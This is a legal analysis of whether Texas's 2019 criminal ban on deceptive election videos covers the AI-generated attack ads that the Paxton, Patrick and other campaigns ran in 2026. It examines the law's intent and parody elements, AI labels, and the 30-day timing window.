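# The Texas election deepfake law and the 2026 Paxton and Patrick AI ads

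## The two ads and the law they were measured against

In September 2026 two Republican campaigns in Texas released AI-generated videos of their Democratic opponents in scenes that never happened. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, was running for the US Senate, and his ad showed his opponent, James Talarico, reading made-up Bible passages. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, was running for another term, and his ad showed his opponent, Vikki Goodwin, proposing a tax on brisket at a college football game.

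Texas has had a criminal ban on deceptive election videos since 2019, making it one of the oldest such laws in the country. The ban covers only videos made to deceive, and only in the 30 days before an election. Whether it applied to either ad depends first on the law's wording and when the ad ran. Paxton's ad raises a further difficulty because the Senate is a federal office and the ban is a state law. Both ads also raise a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects a good deal of false political speech.

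Such a video is commonly called a deepfake, meaning realistic video, audio or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Texas statute defines its own term, "deep fake video", so a video can be a deepfake in the everyday sense and still fall outside the ban.

### The candidates

Talarico is a state representative and a Presbyterian seminarian, which seems to be why Paxton's ad shows him reading scripture. Their race was close. According to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), Talarico led 48% to 43% among registered voters in a Univision/YouGov survey that ended on 4 September and 42% to 39% in an August University of Texas poll, while Paxton led by one point in an Emerson College poll. As attorney general, Paxton ran the office that defends Texas statutes in court.

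As lieutenant governor, Patrick presides over the Texas Senate. He held that office in 2019 when the Senate passed the ban, and later attempts to add a labelling rule for altered political ads failed in the same chamber. His challenger, Goodwin, is a state representative. A third Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, was running for governor and also appears in Patrick's ad.

Both Republicans lost on 3 November 2026. CBS News reported the projected Senate result in *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). Patrick conceded late that night (Vasquez, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin defeats Dan Patrick in Texas lieutenant governor race*). The lieutenant governor's race had tightened unexpectedly in its last weeks, and Serrano (2026) notes in *Vikki Goodwin ousts longtime Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick* that Patrick had begun naming his opponent and releasing attack ads, unlike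 in his earlier campaigns.

AI-generated depictions of Talarico had appeared in ads before September. An online ad from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, showed him in a dress, singing a reworked "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that it had millions of views. Another conservative group's ad portrayed him as a doctor performing gender transition surgery on children. Those were third-party ads, paid for by groups other than a candidate's campaign. The September ads came from the candidates themselves, and federal broadcasting rules treat a candidate's own ads differently. By late October, *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) was calling Texas a "testing ground" for election law and free speech.

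### Paxton's "King James"

Paxton's ad, "King James", ran on X and YouTube and was out by 9 September. That afternoon, Koithan and Karlis (2026) described it in the San Antonio Current, a local newspaper. Their article, *Texas Republicans rely on AI slop to attack Democratic rivals*, said the ad's release coincided with the Republican midterm convention in Dallas. The two-day convention closed on 10 September with speeches by Vice President JD Vance and then President Trump (Texas Tribune, 2026).

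Paxton's ad opens with the synthetic Talarico reading in the style of Genesis: "In the beginning, God was nonbinary, and he wasn't a Christian." In the reading, God then creates six genders and sends a son who "was a radical feminist and never asked people to worship Him". The figure calls himself "a Christian who hates Christianity". A narrator says Talarico is wrong for Texas, the figure says America is not a Christian nation, and the narrator adds that Talarico is wrong for America too. Paxton then appears on screen and says he approved the message. The ad's wording comes from a near-complete transcript in Blaze Media's *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), which is sympathetic to Paxton. The transcript is fewer than 100 words long, or roughly half a minute of speech.

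The Advocate describes the ad from its first line to Paxton's approval and mentions no AI label. The Dallas Observer reported that Paxton's earlier AI ad against John Cornyn, the sitting Republican senator, carried a disclaimer that the campaign had fabricated the footage with artificial intelligence. If "King James" had no label, the campaign chose to leave it out.

The record is mixed, line by line, on whether Talarico said what the ad attributes to him. Pat Gray, a host on Blaze Media's streaming channel, defended the ad by claiming that Talarico had said all of it, "Just not right after each other".

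- **"A Christian who hates Christianity."** Talarico did once describe himself this way. He went on to explain that he kept returning to the faith because he found the teachings of Jesus more radical than any political or economic philosophy. The ad leaves the explanation out.
- **God as nonbinary.** He has said this too, and later explained that he meant God transcends gender, an idea The Advocate calls consistent with his Mainline Protestant tradition.
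- **Six genders.** This goes back to a legislative debate in 2021, in which he was talking about chromosomal variations and the biological complexity of sex. The ad turns the remark into a divine command.

Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* describes the whole ad in much the same way, as based on real remarks with some of the wording altered and some of the context removed. So Gray has a point about the source material. But Talarico never gave the reading shown in the ad, and a viewer who took it for a recording would have been wrong about what he did, even where the ad was roughly right about what he thinks.

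Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told the San Antonio Current that Paxton and his "billionaire backers" were using deepfakes to "literally put words in James' mouth because they can't rely on facts". Talarico's side did not argue over individual lines. The Advocate asked Paxton's campaign why it had fabricated footage of Talarico when it could have used real video, and got no answer. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on the quotes alone, because the fake exposed him to a backlash against AI from both left and right.

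### Patrick's football ad

Patrick posted his 50-second ad to X a few days earlier, on 5 September, the Saturday of Labor Day weekend, according to *Texas college football brands used in Dan Patrick’s AI campaign ad* (Priest, 2026). In the caption, he announced that college football was back and invited viewers to look at the "failed playbook Goodwin and her socialist squad have for Texas".

The ad is set in three stadiums. At a University of Texas game, Goodwin writes down ideas for new taxes on soda, brisket and happiness, plus a "nostalgia surcharge". When the crowd chants "Texas", she complains, "They should be chanting taxes instead!" Hinojosa appears at Texas Tech, where fans make a gun shape with their fingers, and demands that they get a permit. Talarico eats tofu at a Texas A&M game and asks why the 12th Man, the school's name for its fans, has to be so gendered.

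The ad probably had no label, but the best evidence is indirect. Priest wrote that the ad "appears to be AI-generated", a hedge she would not have needed if a label had been visible, and she mentions no label.

Goodwin first responded in a telephone interview with the San Antonio Current on 9 September, saying that the fake images and invented statements showed a desperate campaign. "I don't really need to lie," she said of her own campaign. She also said that such ads make it hard for viewers to tell fact from fiction. The newspaper supported this by citing a survey by iProov, a company that sells biometric identity checks, in which fewer than 0.1% of respondents reliably identified the deepfakes they saw. The survey tested whether people can spot synthetic footage. A viewer could fail that test and still not believe that Goodwin wants to tax happiness, so the figure supports her point less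 than it seems to.

On 21 September, Leggio (2026) reported in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* that Patrick's campaign had released two ads with AI-generated video of Goodwin. The football ad is presumably one of them; Leggio does not say what the other showed. Both had disappeared from Patrick's X account by 21 September, the day after Goodwin took a criminal complaint to the Travis County sheriff. Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the material "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and added that the campaign had published none of it within 30 days of the election. His first argument concerns the definition of a deep fake video and his second concerns timing, and either would be enough to defeat a prosecution if it held.

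The football ad also caused a dispute, unrelated to AI, over whether Patrick had permission to use the three universities' names and symbols. The universities restrict their use in political advertising, and none of them would tell Priest whether Patrick had permission. Terry Canales, a Democratic state representative, asked the three university presidents the same question and wanted them to seek the ad's removal if they had not authorized it. Texas A&M promised to look into it, but the other two had not replied by 11 September. Andrew Cates, a campaign and election lawyer in Texas, doubted that any of them would act, "because they have a lot to lose politically and financially". As head of the Senate, Patrick has considerable influence over their state funding, and he has repeatedly threatened it.

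### What the ban forbids

The ban began as Senate Bill 751, which passed with almost no opposition. According to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), the Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 in April 2019, the House passed an amended version 141 to 3 in May, and the Senate accepted the amendment 30 to 0 three days later. The law took effect on 1 September 2019.

It added two short subsections to section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. Subsection (d) creates the offence, and subsection (e) defines a deep fake video. Put together, they require a prosecutor to prove all of the following:

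1. The thing in question is a video.
2. It seems to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality".
3. Its maker created it "with the intent to deceive".
4. The accused acted "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election".
5. The accused both created the video and caused its publication or distribution.
6. The publication or distribution took place "within 30 days of an election".

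The list contains two separate intents, and the intent to deceive is harder to prove than the intent to injure a candidate or influence a result. Practically every attack ad aims to injure a candidate or influence a result, so a campaign could hardly deny that part. It can deny that it meant to deceive, and Blakemore's talk of parody is such a denial. The law also requires that the same person create the video and cause its publication, so somebody who merely reposts a stranger's deepfake commits no offence under this subsection.

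The statute does not mention artificial intelligence, so a video altered with conventional editing could qualify as well as an AI-generated one. It contains no express exception for parody or for labeled videos. It creates only a criminal offense and does not give the person in the video a right to sue or to have the video taken down.

That crime is a Class A misdemeanor, the most serious of the three classes in Texas, and carries up to a year in jail, according to the television station KEYT. Subsection (c), which is older than the ban, sets the penalty for every offence in the section. The older offences concern political messages that hide their source. They are little use against these two ads because Patrick posted his from his own account and Paxton appeared in his to approve it.

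A neighbouring provision, section 255.001, requires political advertising that expressly urges a vote to disclose that it is political advertising and who paid for or authorized it. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $4,000. The provision does not require an ad to disclose how its images were made.

Some press coverage of the ads got the law wrong. In its article of 9 September the San Antonio Current stated that "there are no laws regulating the use of AI in political ads". Texas had had such a law since 2019, though its text never uses the term "AI". The newspaper later mentioned the law when Koithan (2026), in *Candidate Vikki Goodwin reports Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick to law enforcement*, reported Goodwin's claim that Patrick had broken it. At the end of October KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what they say about candidates* (2026) described deepfakes and AI-generated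 political ads as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election. That is closer to the law but overstates the ban, because even in those 30 days a campaign may run an AI-generated ad without committing this offence if nobody made it to deceive.

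## What counts as a deceptive video: definition, intent and parody

Both September ads showed invented scenes, but either campaign could admit that and still deny breaking the law, because the definition requires that a video be made "with the intent to deceive". Most of the disagreement over AI campaign ads is about that intent. The rest of the definition is easier to meet, although it excludes some fakes that many people would expect a deepfake law to cover.

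### What the video has to show

The person in the video must be real but need not be a candidate. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed ads from the March 2026 primaries and found one with synthetic versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Kat Wall, a Republican running for the state House, had published it to mock her opponent, Angelia Orr. Putin and Xi count as real people under the ban.

A deceptive video does not have to be an attack. Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman who sought the Senate nomination, released an ad in February that ends with her standing among dozens of supporters. Google's chatbot Gemini identified that image as AI-made, and her campaign responded to critics without addressing whether it had used AI. If the crowd was AI-generated, her flattering ad showed a real person at a gathering that never took place.

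Cornyn posted AI-generated images and videos of Talarico as "Taxula", a fanged vampire clutching a tax bill. Viewers would recognise Talarico in these cartoons but would not think they showed something he had really done.

Most of these ads show people talking, so it matters whether speech counts as "an action", and it very probably does. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019) says that Bryan Hughes, the state senator who wrote the bill, was worried about fakes of a person "saying and/or doing" things. The House committee's analysis, in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2019), describes the same worry. The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* also defines an "act" to include speech, and its opening titles apply to offences in other statutes.

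A defence lawyer could still argue that speaking alone is not "performing an action", since legislators could have written "saying or doing". The Penal Code sets aside the old rule that courts read criminal statutes narrowly, but it does so for its own offences, and the ban is in the Election Code. The point may seldom decide a case, because people who talk in campaign videos are usually doing something else as well. The fake Talarico reads aloud, and the fake Goodwin writes down taxes in a football stadium.

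Whether an action "did not occur" depends on whether the event shown took place and has little to do with the accuracy of the words. The Dallas Observer checked an ad that used a real clip of Talarico saying "I love the trans children". In the full 2023 interview, a podcast host had asked him to name something he loved other than family or friends. He named the trans children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to advocate for their humanity. The newspaper judged the clip dishonest, but he did say those words on camera, so a campaign could run it the night before an election without violating the ban. If the same campaign showed a synthetic Talarico reading out the whole answer word for word, it would be showing an action that did not occur.

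### Two separate intents

Cornyn's ad about Wesley Hunt, a congressman and rival in the Republican Senate primary, illustrates the difference between intent to injure a candidate and intent to deceive. The ad, which Cornyn posted on 21 January 2026, used AI footage of Hunt parading a Pomeranian to portray him as a "show dog", with the tagline "That dog don't hunt". Shamy describes the aim as emasculating Hunt. Cornyn's campaign clearly wanted to hurt Hunt's candidacy, but it is much less clear that anyone wanted voters to believe the footage was real.

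The law also requires the two intents at different times. The accused must intend to injure a candidate or influence an election both when making the video and when causing its publication. The intent to deceive is part of the definition of a deep fake video, so somebody must have it when the video is made. If an editor fakes a clip as an office joke and a campaign manager later posts it as genuine, the post is deceptive, but the clip doesn't meet the definition because nobody created it to deceive.

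In the affidavit that Leggio quotes, Goodwin accused Patrick of wanting to "deceive Texans, injure a candidate, or influence the result", presenting the three as alternatives. The statute requires a prosecutor to prove the intent to deceive and one of the other two. Her affidavit is more useful for showing that the action did not occur, which is a separate element. She swore that she never did or said the things shown, and that is good evidence on this point.

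The statute does not specify what the viewer must be deceived about. On a narrow reading, the maker must want viewers to think the event in the video happened. A broader reading would also cover a maker who wants to mislead viewers about the candidate's views, even if those viewers can tell the footage is fake.

The narrow reading is better. The bill as Hughes filed it defined a deep fake video as one made with AI that, "with the intent to deceive, appears to depict" a real person doing something that never happened. In that wording, the deception plainly concerned the appearance of the footage. The enacted text moves "with the intent to deceive" to follow the word "created", which loosens that connection a little. But the House committee listed only one substantial change, the removal of artificial intelligence from the definition, so the rewording was probably a matter of drafting.

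### When a consultant makes the video

The requirement that one person both create the video and cause its publication looks hard for prosecutors to meet, because campaigns often pay others to make their ads. FP1 Strategies, a Republican consultancy, said that its creative director, Trent Wisecup, produced the Hunt ad. On a very literal reading, Wisecup created the video and Cornyn's campaign published it, so no one person did both.

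That reading probably fails, because to "cause" publication is broader than to publish. A consultant who makes an ad and hands it to a client for release has arguably caused its publication too. The client can then be responsible for the consultant's offence under chapter 7 of the Texas Legislature's *Penal Code*, which holds a person criminally responsible for soliciting, directing or aiding another person's offence with intent to promote it. The chapter also covers a person who has the required intent and gets an innocent person to do the prohibited act, which would fit a candidate who gave misleading instructions to an unsuspecting editor. These rules also apply to Election Code offences. The Penal Code counts a company as a "person", so a prosecutor could charge the consultancy itself.

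A prosecutor would still have to prove that the candidate shared the deceptive aim, and candidates can say they left the details to others. One candidate did so within weeks of the law taking effect. In October 2019, according to Click2Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee* (2019), Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, accused a challenger, Tony Buzbee, of breaking the new law with an ad on television and online. Turner said the ad showed a fake text message between him and a city intern, and doctored photographs of the two of them. When a reporter asked Buzbee whether he had created the text message graphic, he replied, "Well I didn't, but the ad people," according to FOX 26 Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee's attack ad*.

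Turner's accusation had other weaknesses. The graphic showed a phone screen, which does not obviously depict Turner doing anything. Buzbee called it an artistic rendering of a real exchange and said phone records showed the mayor texting the intern at 10:59 on a Sunday night. If so, the action did occur, regardless of how the screen looked. Turner's campaign also complained that the ad had widened his nose, but that change did not depict him performing an action.

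Paxton and Patrick would have had more trouble distancing themselves from the September ads. Paxton appears in his ad to say he approved it, and Patrick's was posted on his own account. These facts don't prove who made the videos or why, but they make it hard for either man to claim he didn't know what was in his ad.

In 2024 testimony to the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies, election lawyer Andrew Cates noted that the US Copyright Office and a federal court had refused copyright in AI output because it had no human author. He asked whether Texas laws on what a "person" produces would then apply to AI-made political advertising at all. The deepfake ban, at least, should apply. Copyright depends on who contributed the creative expression, but somebody who types instructions into a video generator and keeps the result has created a video in any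 ordinary sense, even if nobody owns the copyright in it.

### A mailer, a robocall and a "dramatic reading"

In April 2024 the political action committee Club for Growth Action paid for a mailer attacking Dade Phelan, then the Republican Speaker of the Texas House. One side had a fake image of him hugging Nancy Pelosi, and the other had a fake image of him at a lectern at a Democratic news conference. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the hug appeared to be an altered picture of Pelosi with Hakeem Jeffries, her successor as the House Democratic leader.

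The mailer showed a real person and an action that did not occur, and Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who chaired the House AI committee, thought its makers had meant to deceive. But it was not a video, and Cates told the committee, "It's not against the law here." Capriglione asked what a video was if not "multiple images played really quickly". The mailer's two still pictures do not fit that description, and he accepted that the legislature might need to update the law. Phelan later used the doctored picture in an ad to show how far his primary opponent would go. Even in a video, that use would lack the intent to deceive, because its purpose was to expose the fake.

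The ban also excludes cloned audio, because it covers only video. In 2024 a consultant for Dean Phillips's presidential campaign hired someone to imitate Joe Biden's voice with AI for a robocall that urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The call was clearly meant to deceive voters, yet a similar one in Texas would fall outside the ban. Cates wanted legislators to extend the definition to audio, speech and text. Someone could turn the recording into a video by laying it over a photograph of Biden, but it would be arguable whether a motionless face "appears to depict" a person performing an action. Making the lips move would remove most of that doubt.

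An ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the campaign arm of the Senate Republicans, came much closer to the definition. It was out by 11 March 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026) described it. For most of the ad's 85 seconds, a lifelike deepfake of Talarico faces the camera and reads old social media posts about race, religion and transgender people. Talarico wrote the posts, but Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) notes that the footage of him reading them was not real.

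The AI version of Talarico also praises himself between posts. In the NRSC's transcript, he says "So true, so true" after one about radicalized white men and "Should have been a preacher" after another about his upbringing. In his CNN report *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made such comments. A source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the ad used "Talarico's real words" but said nothing about the added ones.

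The ad is a video, it depicts a real person, and he did not perform the reading. All of this is true even though the posts are real. Their being real has some bearing on intent, because a committee that quotes a man correctly can say that it misled nobody about his opinions. On the narrow reading of intent, though, what matters is whether the committee wanted viewers to believe the performance was real.

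The evidence on whether the ad is deceptive is mixed. A narrator calls it a "dramatic reading" at the start and end, and the words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen almost throughout. But "dramatic reading" could also describe a recording by Talarico himself, and the AI label is small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley who specialises in digital forensics, missed the label the first time he watched. He called the fake "hyper-realistic" and said that seeing a candidate read his posts "lands differently" from the posts alone and could reasonably count as deceptive.

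The added comments are the committee's weakest point because they show Talarico taking pride in each post today and aren't based on any real post. Still, a label on screen for more than a minute would give any jury a reason to doubt that the committee intended to deceive people.

### The parody argument

Allen Blakemore, Patrick's spokesman, called the material an obvious parody and added, "No reasonable person could view it any other way." As a defence under the statute, the argument has three steps:

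1. The scenes are so exaggerated that no reasonable viewer would think they happened.
2. A campaign that makes something so unbelievable does not intend anyone to believe it.
3. A video that nobody was supposed to believe lacks the intent to deceive, so it is not a deep fake video.

Guidry (2024) argues in the legal commentary *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* that the intent requirement keeps parody and satire outside the ban, which is correct on a narrow reading of the statute. This protection depends entirely on what the maker intended, so a campaign that hoped to fool people is not protected by calling the video a parody afterwards.

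The second step moves from how viewers would react to what the campaign intended, and the two can differ. A person can try to deceive viewers and fail. A campaign can expect most viewers to get the joke while hoping some will not, and the statute does not require the maker to aim at reasonable viewers. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told the Tribune that "lots of people mistake parody for actual content" because they scroll quickly and miss the clues. She added that the makers of fake ads are too often "happy if they're taken literally".

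However, a prosecutor would need evidence that the video's makers intended the misunderstanding, not just that they were happy about it. The best evidence would usually be the video itself. Jurors would ask what the makers must have expected people to think, so a reasonable viewer's understanding of the video would still matter as evidence of intent.

The first step is therefore the important one, and it depends partly on individual lines. No one would believe that Goodwin had proposed a tax on happiness, and a brisket tax would be nearly as implausible in Texas. But several American cities have adopted soda taxes, and a viewer could easily believe that a Democrat had proposed one. Patrick's ad puts all of these in the same scene. The absurd proposals make it clear to most viewers that the scene is a joke, but not which parts of it are invented.

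Critics of such ads can therefore reply that an obvious exaggeration may still convey a false claim. A viewer who knows that Goodwin never complained about a chant at a football game may still come to believe that she plans to raise taxes. Few viewers of the earlier ad showing Talarico as a surgeon would have thought he was one, but some may have drawn conclusions about what he would allow surgeons to do. This is a fair criticism of the ads, and it explains why campaigns make them.

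It is much weaker as a basis for prosecution, because it needs the broader reading of "deceive". That reading would make the offence cover a large share of ordinary political satire, which exaggerates a politician's conduct to comment on the politician's views. A jury would also have to decide whether "Goodwin wants higher taxes" is false, and campaigns argue about claims like that in every election. Because the Constitution protects satire, a court would be even less willing to read the statute so broadly.

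### What an AI label proves about intent

Under the ban, a label matters only as evidence of the maker's intent. A large, plain label at the start of a video is strong evidence that the maker wanted people to know it was fake. A label that hardly anybody can read is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the campaign knew viewers might be misled. The campaign could have wanted to warn them or to have an excuse ready if somebody complained.

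Paxton's January 2026 ad against Cornyn showed the senator two-stepping with Crockett in a honky-tonk and later swing dancing with her in the Senate. The idea came from Cornyn's 2024 remark to the Texas Tribune that he had offered to be Crockett's "dance partner" in getting bills passed. According to Dale, small text at the end disclosed that "certain video" was AI "satire that does not represent real events". The Dallas Observer put the type at about size 2.5 and said that it appeared in the final seconds.

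A viewer who scrolled away early would have missed the label. But the newspaper also found it hard to believe that anyone could be fooled, and the Tribune's reviewer pointed to dancers without faces and movements that looked like animation. Paxton's campaign therefore has a good argument that it didn't intend to deceive anyone with that ad, and the argument would be nearly as strong without the label. Wall's ad ended with a clearer disclosure, in which the narrator says aloud that it is a parody made with AI video tools. This also comes late, but viewers don't have to read small print to notice it.

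The Hunt ad had no disclosure and was more convincing. It showed a congressman holding a small dog, which is a plausible scene. The Tribune ran the ad through AI-detection tools, which gave a 99% probability that it was AI-made, though the newspaper warned that such tools make mistakes. Its reporter also noticed blurred signs and an oddly folded flag, which a casual viewer might well miss.

In those respects the Hunt ad was closer to a deep fake video than the dancing ad, even though its subject was more trivial. The ban does not require the deception to be about anything important. If Cornyn's campaign had intended people to believe the Pomeranian was real, that would have satisfied this element. The missing AI label does not show that intent, because Texas law did not require one and a campaign could leave it off for design reasons or out of habit.

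If labels become normal, a missing one will be stronger evidence of intent to deceive. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Dale that campaigns seemed to be moving towards using synthetic media openly, "as long as viewers are told what they're seeing". By September 2026 that was not yet general practice in Texas, although Paxton's campaign had used a label in January and so knew how to add one.

### How the September ads fare

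Patrick's football ad meets every part of the definition except, probably, the intent to deceive. It is a video that shows three real people doing things they never did. The footage may have looked real enough, and the ad probably carried no label. But the caption made a football joke about a "failed playbook", and the scenes include a happiness tax and Talarico eating tofu among Texas A&M fans. A campaign that wanted voters to believe it had secretly filmed Goodwin would not have made this ad. A prosecutor could cite the soda tax, but it probably would not be enough for a conviction. This conclusion applies only to the football ad, because Blakemore's talk of parody does not establish what was in the campaign's second AI video of Goodwin.

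Paxton's "King James" is the stronger case for a prosecutor. It is a video of a real person, Talarico, giving a reading he never gave. Even Blaze Media, which defended the ad, called it a "fictional monologue". Several things also suggest that Paxton's campaign wanted the ad to pass as real. Axios described it as realistic. Talarico is a seminarian, so it is believable that he would read scripture aloud. The ad also apparently had no AI label, unlike the campaign's much less convincing ad in January.

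The real quotations also make the fake easier to believe. Talarico did say "God is nonbinary" in a 2021 Texas House floor speech against a bill on transgender students in school sports. The Texas Tribune reports that he went on to call God "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between". A voter who had heard about that speech would have had less reason to doubt the video.

Paxton could defend the ad as a parody, since it rewrites the opening of Genesis, its title puns on Talarico's first name and the King James Bible, and no aspiring minister would read such a text aloud. He could also defend it as accurate. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, found that the synthetic Talarico repeats several statements the real one made, some without their context. But the more Paxton's side insists that Talarico really said these things,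 the harder it is to maintain that viewers weren't supposed to think he had. Accuracy also doesn't rebut the charge of intent to deceive, just as it didn't for the NRSC, because a campaign can believe every word it attributes to an opponent and still want viewers to mistake a fake performance for a real one.

"King James" was probably a deep fake video as the statute defines it. But a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the argument that the ad was burlesque is plausible enough to leave a jury with that doubt. To remove it, a prosecutor would want the scripts, drafts and messages from the making of the ad, especially any discussion of whether to label it.

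## The 30-day window and the complaint against Patrick

The Texas ban covers only publication or distribution "within 30 days of an election", so a campaign can make a video meant to fool voters and stay within the law if it publishes early enough. Election day was Tuesday 3 November 2026, so the 30-day window opened on Sunday 4 October.

Patrick posted his football ad to X on 5 September, 59 days before the election. The San Antonio Current dates it only to Labor Day weekend, which ended 57 days before the election. Paxton's "King James" was out by 9 September, at least 55 days before the election. The release date of Patrick's second AI video of Goodwin is unclear, but it was online by 19 September, at least 45 days before the election.

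| Event | Date | Days before election day | Days before early voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick posts the football ad | 5 September | 59 | 44 |
| Paxton's "King James" is out | 9 September | 55 | 40 |
| Goodwin files her complaint | 19 September | 45 | 30 |
| Patrick's videos disappear from X | 20 September | 44 | 29 |
| The 30-day window opens | 4 October | 30 | 15 |
| In-person early voting begins | 19 October | 15 | 0 |

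On an ordinary count, then, both campaigns released their ads weeks too early to commit the offence. Goodwin counted from early voting instead.

### Goodwin's complaint

On Saturday 19 September, Goodwin filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office in Austin, along with a sworn affidavit that she shared with the Texas Tribune. According to Leggio, she swore that the person in the video looked like her but "it was not actually me". She called Patrick's behaviour criminal and wrote that "No one is above the law in Texas". She added that it was "unconscionable" to leave the videos on the internet with mail ballots about to go out.

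The affidavit accuses Patrick of posting the video, but the passages Leggio quotes do not accuse him of making it. The ban applies only if the same person creates a video and causes its publication. A prosecutor could try to meet the creation requirement by showing that Patrick ordered the video from someone else.

The posts were still public when Goodwin filed, and they came down the next day, according to her communications director, Sophia Mirto. Mirto said the removal "seems like an admission of guilt" and that Patrick "still broke the law". The removal is weak evidence of guilt. Patrick's campaign already faced questions about its use of university symbols in the football ad, which gave it another reason to remove that one. A campaign that wanted to comply with the ban would also have removed the posts before 4 October.

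Allen Blakemore, Patrick's spokesman, replied with his arguments about parody and timing. On an ordinary count of the 30 days, the timing argument had to be correct when he made it, because he spoke in September, before the window opened. For the same reason, we can't tell from his statement what the campaign did in October.

### Counting from early voting

Goodwin argued that the posts were illegal because in-person early voting would begin on 19 October and mail ballots would go out sooner. She filed on 19 September, exactly 30 days before early voting began and the first day her argument could work. She may have chosen the date for that reason.

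Even on Goodwin's count, though, Patrick posted the football ad 44 days before early voting, two weeks before the window opened. Her argument covers the ad only if a campaign keeps publishing a video for as long as it leaves it online. Goodwin therefore had to win two disputed points of law, and even then the ad would have been inside the window for only two days, 19 and 20 September.

The ban's purpose gives her some support. Bryan Hughes, the senator who wrote it, described a threat to "the electoral process" in his statement of intent for the Texas Legislature's *S.B. 751* (2019). Early voting is part of that process, and a fake that misleads a voter on 19 October does as much damage as one that misleads a voter on 3 November. But Hughes also wrote that the state probably could not ban the technology altogether and should limit it narrowly, which his bill did partly through a short window.

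The wording counts against her argument. The Texas Election Code's general definitions do not define "election" by itself, but they treat an election as an event with a date. A general election, for instance, "regularly recurs at fixed dates". Elsewhere the Code counts the early voting period in days before election day, which suggests that the election has not yet begun when early voting starts.

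Two sections before the ban, Texas's political advertising rules set another window counted back from an election. Broadcasters must give political advertisers their lowest rates "during the 60 days preceding a general or special election". If an election began with early voting, that discount would have started on 20 August in 2026 instead of 4 September.

Goodwin's best reply is that the Code sometimes uses "election" for the whole process, as when it refers to "the conduct of elections". The ban also says "an election" where legislators could have written "election day". A 2023 Texas bill would have replaced the 30-day window with a period of 90 days before "the date of the election". Its drafters may have thought the existing wording was imprecise, or they may equally have wanted only a longer window. The bill never became law, so it is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2019.

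Mail ballots make her reading harder to apply. Federal law requires states to send ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant by 19 September. If the 30 days are counted back from the first mailing, the window opened by 20 August, and both September ads appeared inside it. But counties do not all send their ballots on the same day, so a campaign could not know from the calendar when its conduct became criminal.

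That uncertainty matters because Texas courts read criminal offences outside the Penal Code strictly and resolve real doubt in favour of the accused. Since 2021 the Election Code has also required public officials to "strictly construe" its provisions, but the purpose of that rule is to make elections uniform and reduce fraud, which doesn't obviously help either side here.

A strict reading would also resolve two other ambiguities in the phrase "within 30 days of an election". First, "an election" could literally mean any election, including one in which neither the ad's sponsor nor its target is a candidate. Cornyn's campaign posted its AI video of Wesley Hunt and the Pomeranian on 21 January 2026, 41 days before the Republican primary but only ten days before a special congressional runoff in Houston, in which neither man was running. Second, "of" can cover the days after an election as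 well as the days before it. The Republican Senate committee's deepfake of Talarico reading his old posts was out by 11 March, eight days after the primary.

A court seems very unlikely to convict anyone on either basis. The sensible reading is that the window covers the 30 days before the election the accused was trying to affect. That election can be a primary, because the Code applies to primaries too. The window for the 3 March primary opened on 1 February, so it covered Jasmine Crockett's February ad with the apparently AI-made crowd. Paxton's video of Cornyn dancing with Crockett first appeared in January, before the window opened.

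On that reading, the window for the September ads opens on 4 October. Goodwin's argument for an earlier date probably misinterprets the law as it stood, though it is understandable as a criticism of that law because many Texans vote before election day.

### Leaving a video online

A campaign could post a deceptive video in September and leave it up unchanged, and people could still be watching it in October, after the 30-day window has opened.

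A prosecutor would start with the word "causes". The accused must cause the video "to be published or distributed within 30 days of an election", but the act that causes this can come well before the window opens. A campaign that sent a fake to a television station in September and booked it for 20 October would have acted outside the window but plainly caused a broadcast inside it. An upload is similar in some ways. When somebody presses play in October, the platform sends out the video because the campaign put it there and left it public. "Distributed" describes that fairly well, even if the campaign "published" the video only once.

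This argument is much better than the one about early voting, but there are good reasons to doubt it. In section 255.001, which requires political ads to identify who paid for them, legislators made it a violation to "continue to use" an ad without the disclosure. They also specified when a "continuing violation" occurs. A person who learns that campaign signs lack the disclosure avoids one by trying in good faith to remove or correct them, while other printed material already in circulation can stay there. The legislature amended that section in 2019, the year it passed the ban, and both changes took effect on 1 September. Legislators therefore had a model for dealing with old ads that stay in circulation, but they put nothing like it in the ban.

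A prosecutor would face another difficulty because, under the Penal Code's general principles of criminal responsibility, a failure to act is not a crime unless the law makes it one or imposes a duty to act. The ban doesn't require anyone to take a video down, so the prosecutor would have to treat the original upload as the criminal act and argue that it kept causing distribution for weeks.

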